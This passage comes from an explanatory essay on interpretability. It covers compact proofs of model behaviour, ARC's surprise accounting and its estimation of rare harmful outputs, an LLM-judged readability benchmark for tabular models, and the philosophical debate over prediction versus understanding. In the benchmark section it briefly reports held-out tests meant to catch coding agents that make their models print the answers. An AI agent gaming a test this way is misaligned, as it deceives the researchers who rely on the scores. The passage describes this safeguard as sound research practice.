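| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Use the head's structure | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The middle proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues show that if the model is right on all the relevant sequences of this kind, it must be right on the others too. The shortest proof also relies on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, and it has to assume the worst case for whatever else affects attention.

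The guarantee depends on more than the proof's length. The shortest proof separates the average of certain quantities from their variation before it assumes the worst case. Without that step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9% at about the same number of operations. Across the 151 models, the guarantee was also tighter where the simplified account of attention was more accurate, but this accuracy explained well under half of the variation in the guarantee, even for the type of proof with the clearest trend. A loose guarantee can therefore be a sign that a short explanation is unfaithful.

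Like VPD's adversary, a proof sets the unexplained parts to their most damaging values, but it has to cover all possible values, while the adversary only searches for bad ones. This strictness is also the main weakness of proofs. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the errors were small, but combining them in the worst way gave an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. A large model has many more places for errors to combine.

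*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless recommends using compact proofs to score explanations from any method, because they treat accuracy and simplicity equally. Later work has tried to write the proofs automatically. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) starts from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary whose features each describe activity in many layers. The resulting proof gives no useful limits for a whole language model of 33 million parameters, but it does give meaningful limits within single MLP layers.

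Much of the error comes from units that receive input from several features at once, because the activation function mixes them, so the study added a penalty on every feature except the largest at each unit. This raised the largest feature's average share of the input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's activity. In the middle layer, with a stronger penalty, the largest feature at each unit recovered 63% of what all the features recovered together, compared with 10% without the penalty. But stronger penalties made the full reconstruction much worse.

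Another option is to prove a narrower claim. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements about attention, such as which positions receive the most, for all inputs within a limited distance of a given one. A researcher can then tell whether an observation still holds after small changes to the input, but not how the model behaves in general.

### Counting what remains surprising

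The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, funded the work on compact proofs but doubts that proofs can ever cover large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that proving a lack of structure is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although everyone expects it. A proof about a network has to rule out every unlikely way its parts could combine to make the claim false.

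ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which assumes that parts are unrelated until somebody points out a relation. It gives a best guess instead of a guarantee, and new evidence can overturn that guess. On the largest-of-four task, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

ARC scores such explanations by adding two quantities, both in bits. The first is the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning the coincidences it has to point out. The second is how surprising the behaviour remains to someone who knows the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs.

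| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, the AND and OR gates follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE and takes one bit to encode. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three times in four, so under that explanation each TRUE output takes log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The two patterns together show that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, so the last gate computes "X or not X", which is always true.

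The 23-bit explanation has the best total by a wide margin, even though it is the longest in the table. Such explanations may be hard to find with a search that requires a clear gain at every step. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so the search would stop just before reaching the 23-bit explanation.

The sum looks like the two-part code, but surprise accounting is used to explain why this particular circuit behaves as it does. The best two-part code for the 256 outputs would be "always TRUE", which takes a few bits and ignores the gates. Surprise accounting also provides a rule for when to stop looking for a lower total. Whoever built the circuit had to make 23 yes-or-no choices to match the bottom half to the top, so there is no reason to expect an explanation with a total below 23 bits. For a trained network, the corresponding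 figure is the amount of selection that training applied, which is much harder to calculate.

None of this requires a human reader. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm uses it to estimate how often the network will do something without running it on random inputs. Suppose a disastrous output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see it once. An algorithm given the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million samples in total.

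ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that clearly beat random sampling for wide networks with random weights. The next step is trained networks. If the approach works there, it could make networks safer without making them easier for people to understand.

### Testing whether a reader can use it

Readability can be tested directly, by giving a reader the explanation and asking questions. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as the reader. The paper studies small statistical models that predict a number from a table of data, not the insides of neural networks. Each statistical model prints a description of itself, such as an equation or a set of rules. GPT-4o sees only this text and must answer questions such as what the statistical model predicts for a given input or which input would produce a given prediction.

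Singh and colleagues wrote 200 such tests. Coding agents then invented new kinds of model and revised them repeatedly, using 43 of the tests and 65 datasets as feedback. The other 157 tests checked that the agents hadn't made their models print the answers.

| Model | Prediction rank (0 is best, 1 is worst) | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a neural network | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM, invented by an agent | 0.19 | 71% |
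| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, invented by an agent | 0.36 | 80% |

Among the existing models, the most readable were far less accurate. Linear regression passed 69% of the tests, but the models in its readability range had prediction ranks between 0.60 and 0.82. HingeEBM is about as readable as linear regression and predicts nearly as well as TabPFN, so on these datasets much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and readability came from the choice of models. Four data analysis agents also improved by between 8% and 73% on a separate benchmark when given access to the new models.

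The tests also show that a short text isn't always usable. In one example, the printed model is a single equation with three inputs. The reader could predict its output but failed to work backwards from a chosen output to an input, although the equation contains everything needed to do so. A decision tree lists its possible predictions at the ends of its branches, which makes working backwards easy even if the tree takes up more space.

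The score is still a poor substitute for tests on people. GPT-4o can process pages of coefficients that would tire a human reader, and newer language models could probably pass with longer and messier text. A researcher could apply the same method to a printed decomposition of a network, much as others have tested descriptions of single units, but would need human readers to find out whether people can follow it.

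### Prediction against understanding

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta doubts that better methods will remove the conflict. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2020), she counts a model as intelligible if a scientist can tell roughly how it will behave without doing the exact calculation. Her examples are models of what neurons in the brain compute.

In an early model of the motor cortex, each neuron has a preferred direction of arm movement, and the model predicts the movement by adding up these directions, giving more weight to neurons that fire faster. It is easy to see that if the neurons that prefer left fire more, the predicted movement shifts left. The model wrongly assumes that the preferred directions are evenly spread, yet researchers used it for decades to control cursors and robotic limbs. Recurrent neural networks now do this better,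 but their users can't say in advance how a change in firing will alter the movement. Similarly, in the visual system, models that add up the light in different parts of a neuron's field of view predict responses to dots and bars but fail on natural images, while neural networks succeed on them.

Chirimuuta argues that the old models were intelligible because scientists could draw them as simple wiring diagrams, their assumptions were explicit, they were mostly linear, and their equations were available to read. Neural networks lose these properties because they can fit a complicated nonlinear function, which is also why they predict well. Reverse engineering would be of limited help, because the recovered equation would still be nonlinear and have many more terms. She limits the claim to systems that really are this complicated, especially when scientists want predictions outside controlled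 experiments.

Her conclusion challenges the demand for faithfulness. If a false but simple model can give more understanding than a true but complicated one, the most readable account of a network may be one that simplifies what the network does. Such an account may be acceptable for teaching, but it is risky for someone who needs to know how the network will behave in an unusual case, where the simplification is most likely to fail.

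Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that Chirimuuta conflates how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps people understand the brain. Scientists can still learn a great deal from a difficult model if they work to interpret it and combine the results with other evidence. Crook and Kästner accept that individual models may become harder to understand as they become more accurate. Applied to artificial networks, their reply implies that a long explanation can be worth having, as long as somebody can eventually use it to answer questions and plan interventions. The reply gives less support to an explanation that is too long for anyone to finish.

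Others argue that compression can improve both. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when they trained it further to infer the forces, its answers implied different laws of gravity for different parts of the data. Newton's single law is far shorter, and it also covers falling apples and tides. A short explanation of this kind predicts more because it has to use the same rule everywhere.

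Physics may be an unusually favourable case, but there is now some evidence from the brain. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, began with a large network that predicts how neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, respond to images. They then compressed it into a separate small model for each neuron. According to ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work*, this reduced 60 million parameters to about 10,000. One of the small models detects dots, and Cowley and colleagues could examine it closely enough to propose a circuit that experimenters can look for in the brain. They found that models of two other visual areas also compress well.

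Most of the original network's size was therefore unnecessary for predicting any one neuron, which weakens the case for a steep trade-off. A model with ten thousand parameters is still much more complex than a sum of light and dark patches, and few people could predict its behaviour at a glance. By Chirimuuta's standard the old models remain easier to understand, but they are no longer the only models whose mechanisms a scientist can take apart and test.
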